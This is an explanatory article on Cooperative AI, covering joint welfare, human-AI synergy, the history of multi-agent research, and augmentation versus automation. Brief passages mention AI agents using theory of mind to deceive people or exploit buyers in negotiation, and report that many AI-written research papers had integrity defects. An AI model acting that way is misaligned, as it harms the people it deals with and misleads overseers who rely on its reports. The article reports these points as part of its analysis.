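# Cooperative AI: improving how groups of people and AI systems solve problems together

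## One agent, one user or a group: what AI research can try to improve

Cooperative AI is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, which is roughly how well off they are as a group. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) gave the field its name and scope in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which distinguishes individual intelligence from social intelligence. Most earlier AI research had tried to raise the individual intelligence of agents, meaning how well one system achieves its goals when scored on its own results. A chess program's rating and the error rate of a program that labels photographs both measure individual intelligence. Social intelligence is "the ability of groups to effectively cooperate to solve the problems they face", and these groups may consist of people, machines, organisations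 or a mixture.

A group can perform badly even when each of its members is capable. If every driver in a city had perfect eyesight and quick reflexes, traffic could still lock up at a junction where nobody would yield. Many experiments study a third case, the person using an AI system, and measure only whether that person does better with AI than without it. Researchers could therefore try to improve at least three things (the system, the user's performance and the group's performance), and a good result for one is not necessarily a good result for the others.

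### Agents, principals and what they want

An agent is anything that acts to achieve goals, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. A principal is the person or body an agent acts for. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of an email assistant that can answer many messages as well as a human secretary. The principal is the owner of the mailbox, whose wishes take priority over the software's own dispositions.

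Suppose two people each have such an assistant, and the assistants must arrange a meeting. Each assistant has to pursue what its owner wants, which is the problem of AI alignment. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" problem because one party has authority over the other. The two owners may also disagree about the date, which is a "horizontal" problem, with more than one principal whose preferences ought to count. Dafoe and colleagues consider this kind of problem central to Cooperative AI. Researchers in the field take the parties' preferences as given and study what the parties can achieve given those preferences.

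The difficulty of the horizontal problem depends on how far the parties' interests agree. In a common-interest situation, whatever is better for one party is better for all. For example, two friends looking for a free evening to spend together do best to compare calendars, and neither has any reason to lie about when they are free. They can still fail if they misunderstand each other or have no way to talk.

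In a mixed-motive situation, the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Suppose a driver in heavy traffic wants to cross several lanes. Another driver would gladly make room, but only if the first keeps moving across instead of settling in front. Both gain from this arrangement, but the first driver might gain a little more by breaking it. This raises questions of trust, deception and promise-keeping that the two friends with their calendars never face.

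In pure conflict, every gain to one party is a loss to the other. Chess is the standard example, provided both players care only about winning.

Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, makes the middle category exact. In the game of Chicken two drivers head straight at each other, and each can swerve or hold course. Dafoe and colleagues attach these payoffs, where a higher number means a result that the driver likes better:

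| | Second driver swerves | Second driver holds course |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| First driver holds course | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |

In the game of Chicken, the drivers' interests conflict because each would most like the other to swerve. But they both want to avoid a crash, which is the worst of the four outcomes for each of them. Talking may not help, since a driver who hears "I am going straight" has a motive to pretend not to have heard. A believable commitment does help. If one driver visibly cannot turn the wheel, the other's best response is to swerve.

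Pure conflict is rare among abstract games. If two players have two options each, and we record only how each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, because two of them will typically have something to gain by working together, if only against the third. A count of abstract games cannot show how often each kind occurs in real life. Dafoe and colleagues say only that they believe pure conflict is relatively rare there too.

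### Three scores from one experiment

Suppose a person working alone scores 80 out of 100 on a task, an AI system alone scores 90, and the two together score 87. Is 87 a good result?

| Measure | How to compute it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Solo AI performance | the AI's score alone | 90 |
| Uplift | person with AI, minus person alone | 87 − 80 = +7 |
| Human-AI synergy | person with AI, minus the better of the two alone | 87 − 90 = −3 |

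The experiment achieved uplift, because the person did better with the AI than without it, but not synergy, because the AI would have scored higher alone. The score of 87 is no use to an engineer who cares about solo performance.

The names vary by author. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call uplift "human augmentation" and define synergy as doing better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, put the same definition in terms of probability, with the final decision more likely to be right than either the human's own judgement or the AI's. They also call this "complementarity". It is more useful to reserve that word for a condition that makes synergy possible, which is that people and AI err on different cases, so each can correct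 the other.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a real experiment with results close to the made-up numbers. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews after being shown an AI's prediction. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%, so uplift was 14 percentage points and synergy was −4. In their newer pooled analysis, in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) again found that combinations did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

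That analysis also shows that researchers can seldom compute both uplift and synergy. Of its 1,955 comparisons between people with AI and people without it, only 171 included a measurement of the AI working alone. Synergy is unknown for the other nine-tenths. A reader who sees the headline "AI improves performance" above one of these studies learns about uplift but cannot tell whether the person added anything to what the AI could do alone.

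Which measure to use depends on the available alternatives. Vaccaro and colleagues grant that uplift is the sensible one where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A hospital that may not let software make a diagnosis can only choose between 80 and 87. A company that could let the software run by itself could get 90, so it loses three points by keeping a person involved.

The measures can also move in opposite directions when the AI improves. Suppose a new version scores 95 alone, and the person working with it now reaches 89. Solo performance has risen by five points and uplift has grown from +7 to +9, but synergy has fallen from −3 to −6. The developer and the user both have reason to be pleased, yet the case for combining the person and the AI is weaker than before. People who disagree about whether AI is "helping" may accept all the same scores but compare the joint score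 with different baselines.

### Why joint welfare needs a rule

The example gives no way to calculate joint welfare, the fourth measure. Its scores count right answers on one task, with one standard of success and, in effect, one principal. With a second principal, we would have to ask whose success is being measured. *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments* (Kraus, 1997) imagined firms whose software agents buy and sell goods from one another on the web. A seller's agent may do very well for its owner by leaving the buyer with a bad bargain. The seller would then have gained uplift, but the buyer and seller together might be no better off.

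Judging how well off the pair is requires a rule for combining their interests, and there are several. The least controversial is the Pareto rule, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, under which a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In Chicken, every other outcome is a Pareto improvement on the crash. But the rule cannot rank those other three outcomes, because any move between them makes one driver worse off.

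Adding up the payoffs doesn't decide between the three outcomes either, since each sums to 2. If we instead choose the outcome where the worse-off driver gets the most, both drivers should swerve, because the lower payoff is then 1 rather than 0.5. Adding payoffs also assumes that half a point means the same to both drivers, and we can't tell that from the table.

Economists have a looser test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. An arrangement passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Suppose a congestion charge saves one commuter time worth £3 a day and costs a second commuter £1 a day. The charge passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because the first commuter could pay the second £1 a day and still be £2 better off. It passes the Pareto test only if the first commuter actually pays.

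Dafoe and colleagues say that for any given situation and set of agents, the problem of improving joint welfare is relatively well defined and unambiguous. That seems right for the crash, which every one of these rules condemns, but too strong for the choice among the remaining outcomes, which many disputes are about in practice. They are more guarded elsewhere in the same work, where they separate an individual perspective, which helps one party achieve its goals among others, from a planner perspective, which pursues "some notion of social welfare" for a whole population through policies and institutions. This wording leaves open which rule to use. A researcher who builds a better negotiating assistant can perhaps leave it open too, but someone who designs the congestion charge has to pick a rule.

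### Where the field came from

Researchers were connecting several AI systems long before they had one that worked well. Multi-agent systems research was first called "distributed AI", according to Lesser and Corkill's history of their laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. In 1976 Robert Kahn, of the American defence research agency DARPA, suggested linking cheap microprocessors by radio so that they could interpret sensor data together. Radio links were too slow for the machines to share all their data, so Lesser had them exchange only their high-level guesses and use those to correct one another's errors. In 1979 he and Lee Erman reported the resulting system, Distributed Hearsay-II, which was one of the first multi-agent systems.

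The following June, 22 people met for the first workshop on the subject. Davis (1980), in *Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI*, described cooperation there as "benevolent" problem solving, where the question is how systems that are perfectly willing to accommodate one another can act as an effective team. His own project with Reid Smith, the contract net, is an example. A machine with too large a problem splits it into pieces and announces them, idle machines send in bids that explain why they are suited to a piece, and the first machine awards each piece to the bidder that seems most appropriate. The vocabulary comes from commerce, but the machines have a common interest. They all serve one task, so no bidder gains by exaggerating. Another participant, Nils Nilsson, addressed why anyone should build several cooperating intelligences before managing to build one. He argued that the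 work might be a prerequisite for ordinary AI, since a sufficiently intelligent system might have to consist of many loosely connected parts.

Kraus examined what happens without the convenient assumption that agents are benevolent. She sorted multi-agent problems along five dimensions: how far the agents share a goal, whether their designers can agree on rules in advance, how many agents there are, whether people are among them, and how many resources communication and computation take. The first dimension runs from agents working toward the same goal, such as two programs that belong to the same firm, to "self-motivated" agents, each seeking its own benefit. Cases where self-motivated agents join forces fall in between.

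One of Kraus's examples concerns information servers in different regions that must agree on which of them will store newly arrived data. Each server has its own preferences about where the data should go, and no central authority decides. The servers take turns proposing an allocation, and every other server accepts it, rejects it or leaves the negotiation. Delay makes all of them worse off, and some allocations are better for every server than ending the negotiation without an agreement. Kraus and her collaborators showed that under these conditions the servers have simple, stable strategies that lead to efficient agreements without delay. Dafoe and colleagues would call this a mixed-motive problem, and they credit Kraus with arguing that such problems deserve study alongside those of pure common interest.

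The best-known successes of the next two decades were in chess, Go, two-player poker and the computer game StarCraft, all of them pure conflict. One technical reason researchers were drawn to such games is that when one player's gain is the other's loss, the strategy that guards best against the worst case is also stable against a clever opponent, and there are efficient methods for finding it. Dafoe and colleagues tried to measure how far research leaned towards conflict by counting citations. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), around 10 to 15% of the citations to multi-agent work went to papers on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. These figures are a rough proxy because papers were classified by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma".

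Their own paper circulated in draft from August 2019, and they prepared the December 2020 version for a workshop on Cooperative AI at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In May 2021 a shorter statement, the *Nature* commentary *Cooperative AI*, reached a wider public. In it, Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel called on scientists to reconceive AI as "deeply social" and criticized the field's "methodological individualism". Larson explains the phrase in the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with Kate Larson about co-operative AI*. Since the 1950s, she says, the usual picture has been of an agent that senses its environment and makes decisions, with no notion that anyone else is there. She thinks it made sense to start with this simplest case, because learning and decision-making were hard enough. But now that many of the basic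 skills are in place, she argues, the simplification is no longer useful.

*Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (University of Waterloo, 2021) reports that the commentary also predicted that work on other kinds of AI will probably not produce cooperative intelligence as a side effect. If that prediction is false, the quickest way to improve cooperation may be to keep building more capable agents and let them work out how to cooperate, which would leave a separate field with much less to do.

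The field quickly attracted funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity announced in the *Nature* commentary, began with a $15 million commitment from a Swiss nonprofit, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*). According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's summary, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the 2020 paper led to the foundation's creation. Dafoe, Hadfield and Graepel now sit on its board. The foundation pays for research grants, doctoral fellowships and workshops, and in 2026 it joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA in a $10 million fund for research on the risks of large numbers of interacting AI agents. The field's central concept, cooperative intelligence, is still somewhat unsettled. The foundation describes it as the skills needed to promote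 cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, and adds that defining those skills fully will take further research.

### Three aims

Research on AI for shared problems can aim to improve one of three things, and the choice affects which projects get funded. The first is the individual agent, measured by its own results, in the expectation that more capable agents will lead to better tools and partners. The second is human performance, measured by what a person can do with an AI system that they could not do without it. The third is the ability of people and machines to work together to find and carry out solutions that leave them jointly better off.

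## The case for making individual systems more capable

People who put individual capability first seldom deny that groups matter, but they argue that a capable enough agent will solve many of a group's problems outright and learn whatever social skills it needs along the way. If they are right, cooperative intelligence will come as a side effect of other AI research, contrary to the prediction in the *Nature* commentary.

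### A formula for individual intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define what makes one machine more capable than another, whatever the two machines are for. They collected definitions from psychologists and computer scientists and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they wrote this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in E

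| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | the agent: any rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far |
| μ | an environment: whatever receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards |
| E | the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ |
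| K(μ) | the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ (its Kolmogorov complexity) |
| Υ(π) | the agent's "universal intelligence" (the letter is a Greek upsilon) |

Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. Half the available reward in the simple environment therefore adds 64 times as much to the score as full reward in the complex one. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to favour agents that try the simplest explanation first. It also favours breadth, so Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

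The formula includes only the agent and the environment, μ. Other people and machines are part of μ, like the weather, and the sum counts only the agent's own reward. In the game of Chicken, for example, an agent facing a driver who always swerves earns 1.5 by holding course and 1 by swerving, before the payoffs are scaled down to fit the limit of 1. Holding course therefore gives the agent a higher score, and the fall in the other driver's payoff from 1 to 0.5 doesn't affect that score.

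A designer can define an environment that rewards the agent according to how well everyone fares. Legg and Hutter say that to test an agent in any given way, it is enough to define the environment fully. But the designer still has to supply a rule for joint welfare, and the measure gives no basis for choosing one.

The weighting also gives little credit for social skill. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A partner that copies the agent's last move would fit within that limit, but a human colleague almost certainly would not, so an agent could work very badly with people and lose almost none of its score. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) raises the related problem that the weights depend on the length of an environment's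 description rather than the difficulty of the task. Legg and Hutter accept that these differ, since a complex environment could give full reward whatever the agent did.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore describes it as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. In practice, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Like the formula, most benchmarks for individual systems score a single agent on many tasks.

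### General methods and cheap computation

The best-known argument for pursuing general capability is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation have far outperformed methods built on human knowledge of the problem. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Within a single project, the available computing power hardly changes, so the quickest way to improve a system is to build in what experts know. But over a slightly longer period, much more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on expert knowledge. Sutton recalls that the chess methods that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed most researchers in the field, who had tried to build in a human understanding of the game.

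Sutton lists "multiple agents", alongside space, objects and symmetries, among the things researchers should stop trying to build into their systems. He thinks these things are endlessly complex, and that researchers should build methods that can discover that complexity instead. On this view, someone who writes a theory of bargaining into a negotiating agent is repeating the chess experts' mistake.

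Sutton's argument seems strong against hand-built theories of other minds. It is a much weaker reason to ignore groups, because it concerns how a system should learn more than what it should learn to do. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, with the rules determining who won, but nobody can replay a salary negotiation a million times with the same employer, and no rule as clear as checkmate determines whether it went well for both sides. A researcher could accept Sutton's whole argument and still use the computation to train agents in groups.

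### Social skill as a by-product

Machines may learn about people even if nobody sets out to teach them. The main evidence comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. Much human writing is about what people want, believe and hide from one another, so a system that predicts it well might acquire theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend.

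Psychologists test children for this ability with stories like this one. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look when she returns? To answer "in the basket", a child has to distinguish Sally's belief from the facts. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Michal Kosinski opened the debate about whether machines have this ability when he reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic tests of this kind, although nobody had trained them for the task. We would expect this result if the case for general capability is right.

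But a model may have met hundreds of versions of such a story in its training text. Suppose the box is made of glass, so that Sally can see the marble as soon as she walks in. A system that has only learned the usual pattern will still answer "in the basket". Researchers disagree sharply about how much of the models' success comes from this kind of pattern-matching. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) cites one paper called *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* and another called *Large language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks*. ("Higher-order" tasks concern beliefs about beliefs, such as what Anne thinks Sally thinks.)

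Models have generally done worse on harder tests. ExploreToM, a 2024 method described in the same survey, searches automatically for belief-tracking stories that models get wrong. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B did only slightly better than chance on these stories, but both models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 later models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, on more than 8,000 items covering 46 kinds of test. Performance was very uneven, with persistent weaknesses in some kinds of reasoning, though these models also have successors now. Some theory of mind probably did arise as a by-product, but unevenly, and nobody has shown that the gaps will close without deliberate work.

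Understanding other people is also different from cooperating with them. A seller's agent that can infer the most a buyer would pay could use this to reach a fair deal quickly, or to charge the buyer that maximum. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) looks at whether language models can induce beliefs in others through planning and action, an ability that can be used to teach or to deceive. In common-interest situations, more understanding is unlikely to do harm, though some trained agents still fail with human partners even then. In mixed-motive situations, the benefit to the group depends on what the agent is trying to achieve.

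### When the human partner adds nothing

Chess offers the clearest example of people becoming unnecessary. In June 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each man free to consult the program Fritz 5. Kasparov hoped to combine human strategy with the program's calculation. The match ended 3–3, according to *The Rise and Fall*, a history of the format. Teams of people and programs later competed in "freestyle" or "centaur" events. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), the people on these teams decided which program to trust when several disagreed, and did not usually add their own chess judgment.

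Then chess programs became so strong that it no longer made sense for a person to choose between them. Choosing between programs has since become worthwhile again, because engines such as Stockfish and AlphaZero work on quite different principles, but another program now does the choosing.

It is harder to say exactly when people stopped helping chess programs play better. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares human-computer teams with computers alone by having a strong program judge the quality of their moves. The first version of the study used Rybka as the judge, which could have biased the results because many of the teams had used earlier versions of it. The author therefore redid the work with Stockfish 4. He also included computer tournaments from the five years after the last freestyle event, which tilted the comparison against the teams because programs had improved in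 the meantime.

A useful partner can become a burden without getting any worse. Suppose a person reviews 100 decisions made by a more capable program, corrects half of its mistakes and wrongly overrules 5% of its correct answers.

| | Program right 70 times in 100 | Program right 98 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the person corrects | 15 | 1 |
| Correct answers the person spoils | 3.5 | 4.9 |
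| Human-AI synergy | +11.5 | −3.9 |

The person has the same skill in both columns. At these rates, the person's help starts to make results worse once the program errs less than about nine times in 100. The person could learn to interfere less, but taken to its limit, this means never interfering, which raises synergy only to zero and leaves the person with nothing to do. Something similar may have happened with the fake hotel reviews, where people with the AI did worse than the AI alone, although pooled experiments are a better guide than one case.

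How well the chess example applies to other tasks depends mostly on what information the person has that the machine lacks. In chess, the board holds all the relevant information and both players know what counts as winning. A patient choosing between a treatment that prolongs life and one that makes it more comfortable has information that medical skill cannot replace. The chess argument is strong for tasks with a fixed, agreed standard of success, but much weaker when the people involved have not yet said what they want.

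### Where capability stands in 2026

Individual AI systems have improved very quickly by the measures that suit them. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later they had saturated the test, meaning that scores were too high to distinguish between good systems.

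The other example comes from METR, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated a length of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its existing tasks could measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which does not come from an AI company, describes the same trend more generally, with evaluations that their designers expected to stay hard for years becoming saturated in months.

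If AI systems could do AI research unaided, each generation could help build a better one, and the case for concentrating on individual capability would be much stronger. Companies' own figures suggest that AI already does a large share of this work, with people still heavily involved. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which the research institute Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

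More than 90% of the work was at AL4 or AL3, where the AI collaborates under close human direction. So at least 64% of Anthropic's AI research was closely directed collaboration, well over twice the share that Claude led. Anthropic reported all these figures itself, based on internal records that included Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company concedes that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

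OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also based on the company's own measurements, reports that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Yet over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. An automated classifier rated the tasks, and one brief correction counted the same as ten long ones, so the figure doesn't measure how much help the agents needed. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities.

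When AI automates part of a process, the remaining human work can limit the whole. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code at Anthropic, human code review became the constraint. Anthropic compares this to Amdahl's law, which describes how much a process speeds up when only one part of it gets faster. If a job takes eight hours of writing and two hours of review, even instant writing makes it only five times faster. People who favor more capable individual systems would automate the review too, while those who care more about the people involved would look for ways to help the reviewers.

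### Two research projects without a human colleague

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a test that does not depend on the companies' own reports. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect a change in the kind of data fed into a model for tables. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and further money for computing. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

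The agents did all the research engineering without help. They debugged their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Their first ideas resembled those of the original researchers, but both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

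The agents pursued their ideas poorly. They dropped promising hypotheses after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviewer they had access to never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same faults as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to rethink the research.

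Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a larger assessment with similar results, in which 114 of 135 AI-generated papers had integrity defects and none met all the criteria that scientists had set. The two studies differ somewhat on honesty, since Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

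Someone who favours individual capability can reasonably answer that the next models will do better. Claude's share of led work at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. But their experiment did not test another remedy, which is brief advice from an experienced researcher. The agents already had a list of most of the faults in their papers, and they needed to know which ones were fatal. A researcher who looked in for ten minutes on the first day might have told them.

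## The case for goals centred on human performance

If ten minutes of a researcher's advice would rescue an AI agent's paper, developers can try to build an agent that judges research as well as the researcher does and no longer needs the advice. They can also build tools that help the researcher spot a paper's fatal flaw sooner and advise more projects. Developers with either goal might say they care about human performance, but the first group uses it as a standard for the machine to reach. The second group wants to improve the researcher's performance, so they judge the machine by whether the researcher does better with it than without it.

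### People as the yardstick

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game" as a test of machine intelligence. A machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. Comparing machines with people has since become routine. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) observe that machine-learning researchers usually consider a problem solved when the best system, working alone, beats a human baseline. They call this habit the "Replacement Paradigm".

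One objection is that human performance is a poor measure of AI. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop giving AI tests designed for people, however well language models score on them. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson worries instead about what will happen to people if machines reach the human level, which he thinks they may well do.

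In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) distinguishes automation, where a machine takes over what people already do, from augmentation, where it lets people do things they could not do before. Both can raise productivity, but they differ in who gains bargaining power. A worker who knows something the employer needs can ask for higher pay and a say in decisions, because the employer cannot buy that knowledge separately from the worker. Once the knowledge is built into a machine, someone can own, copy and sell it, and the worker can no longer withhold it. The trap is that people who lose economic power this way also lose the political means of getting it back. A government could still share out the proceeds of a fully automated economy, but people who were no longer needed would have little power to stop a later government from ending this arrangement.

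Brynjolfsson also argues that automating existing work creates less value in the long run than making new things possible. He imagines engineers in ancient Greece automating every job of their day, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had endless leisure but nothing like modern health or living standards, because most of the value created since then came from new goods and services. He notes that about 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

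Why would anyone choose the less valuable path? Brynjolfsson gives reasons for three groups:

- Researchers like to copy human abilities because the human example proves that the task is possible and useful. It is harder to think of a worthwhile task that nobody has ever done.
- Managers can swap a machine into an existing job without redesigning the business, and they can easily measure the saving. Labour is also the largest cost in almost every company's budget.
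- American tax law favours capital. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains, and a company without employees pays no payroll tax.

The last two reasons would still apply if researchers abandoned human-level benchmarks. That weakens the case against these benchmarks, which may have done much less than payrolls and taxes to push companies towards replacing people. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) similarly asks why critics blame Turing's test rather than an economic model that concentrates the wealth automation generates. It also calls the distinction between automation and augmentation "conceptually vague" and "empirically undertested".

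Brynjolfsson concedes in a note that complements and substitutes are easier to tell apart in theory than in practice, and his own bookshop example shows why. He contrasts Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop by combining people and machines in a new way, with a shop that replaces its cashiers with robots. Amazon augments readers, who can now order almost any book at any hour, but a cashier whose shop closed would probably call it automation. Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power still holds, but applying it seems to require asking each time who is being augmented.

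### People as the beneficiary

The idea of building computers to help people think is nearly as old as the idea of building computers that think. In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech, but no two had measured noise in the same way. He spent several hours on calculations to make the data comparable, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also found, to his embarrassment, that he often chose problems according to how much clerical work they would take.

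*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a division of labour based on a sample of one person. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Computers would do the searching, calculating and plotting in between. Licklider wanted the two to work together closely enough that a person could explore a problem by trial and error, without fully specifying it in advance.

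Licklider distinguished this from systems that engineers had meant to automate fully but could not. The people left in such systems do whatever proved too hard to automate, and they are there "more to help than to be helped". This test is still useful. A programmer who uses AI to try out a design is being helped, but one who spends the day checking AI-written code because nobody has automated the checking may be closer to the people left in those systems.

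Licklider was willing to concede that machines would eventually do most thinking better than people. He argued only that the partnership would last for a "fairly long interim" first. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, which left perhaps 15 years to use the partnership. Licklider added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. OpenAI's report that people still set its research priorities suggests that part of his division of labour still holds in 2026. Another part no longer holds, since the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues formed their own hypotheses, although these were not good enough.

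The engineer Douglas Engelbart gave this aim its best-known name, augmentation. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, set out to improve "the intellectual effectiveness of the individual human being". He treated a person and their tools, concepts and methods as one system, so a better way of organising notes could count as progress, as could a faster computer. Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their own needs and find solutions. On this definition, a machine that gives a person a correct answer they cannot follow only partly augments them.

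### High automation with high control

More capable machines seem to threaten this tradition, because the more the computer does, the less the person decides. A widely cited scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978) has ten levels of automation, with less human control at each successive level. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 5 it carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

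Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers should treat automation and control as two separate dimensions. This gives four kinds of device, with his examples:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | bicycle, piano | camera, lift |
| Low human control | clock, mousetrap | airbag, pacemaker |

Automation and human control can both be high when they apply to different decisions. A modern camera sets the focus and exposure, which leaves the photographer free to choose what to photograph and when. Shneiderman also cites surgical robots, which let surgeons make more precise incisions in hard-to-reach organs.

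When a person and a machine would have to make the same decision, more automation means less human control. An airbag, for example, has to deploy before anyone could approve it. Shneiderman accepts this, and says that designers should "often, but not always" aim for high levels of both. People may also want to do something themselves, such as play the piano, in which case more automation would defeat the purpose.

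He warns against both too much automation and too much human control. Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control system, MCAS, that relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed that it could not fail, so they left it out of the user manual, and pilots weren't trained to override it. Too much human control can also kill, which is why some railways have systems that stop drivers from taking curves too fast.

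The scheme has no unit for measuring control, and people who use it can disagree about where an ordinary product belongs. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) puts a word processor with a spell-checker under low automation and low control, but Shneiderman himself cites spell-checking as automation that designers have carefully made to preserve the user's control. His two dimensions help designers ask good questions, but they can't show that one product gives its users more control than another.

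### What it means for the user to do better

Uplift is the easiest part of success to measure. A developer who takes the user as beneficiary also cares whether the user stays in control, understands more and has a better working life. Kulveit and colleagues list measures for most of these, and they fall roughly under four headings:

| Goal | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Uplift | quality, speed and cost of the work, with and without AI |
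| Control | the user's sense of control; how well the pair recovers from mistakes |
| Understanding | what the user has learned; whether the user relies on the AI when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong |
| Wellbeing | satisfaction and mental effort |

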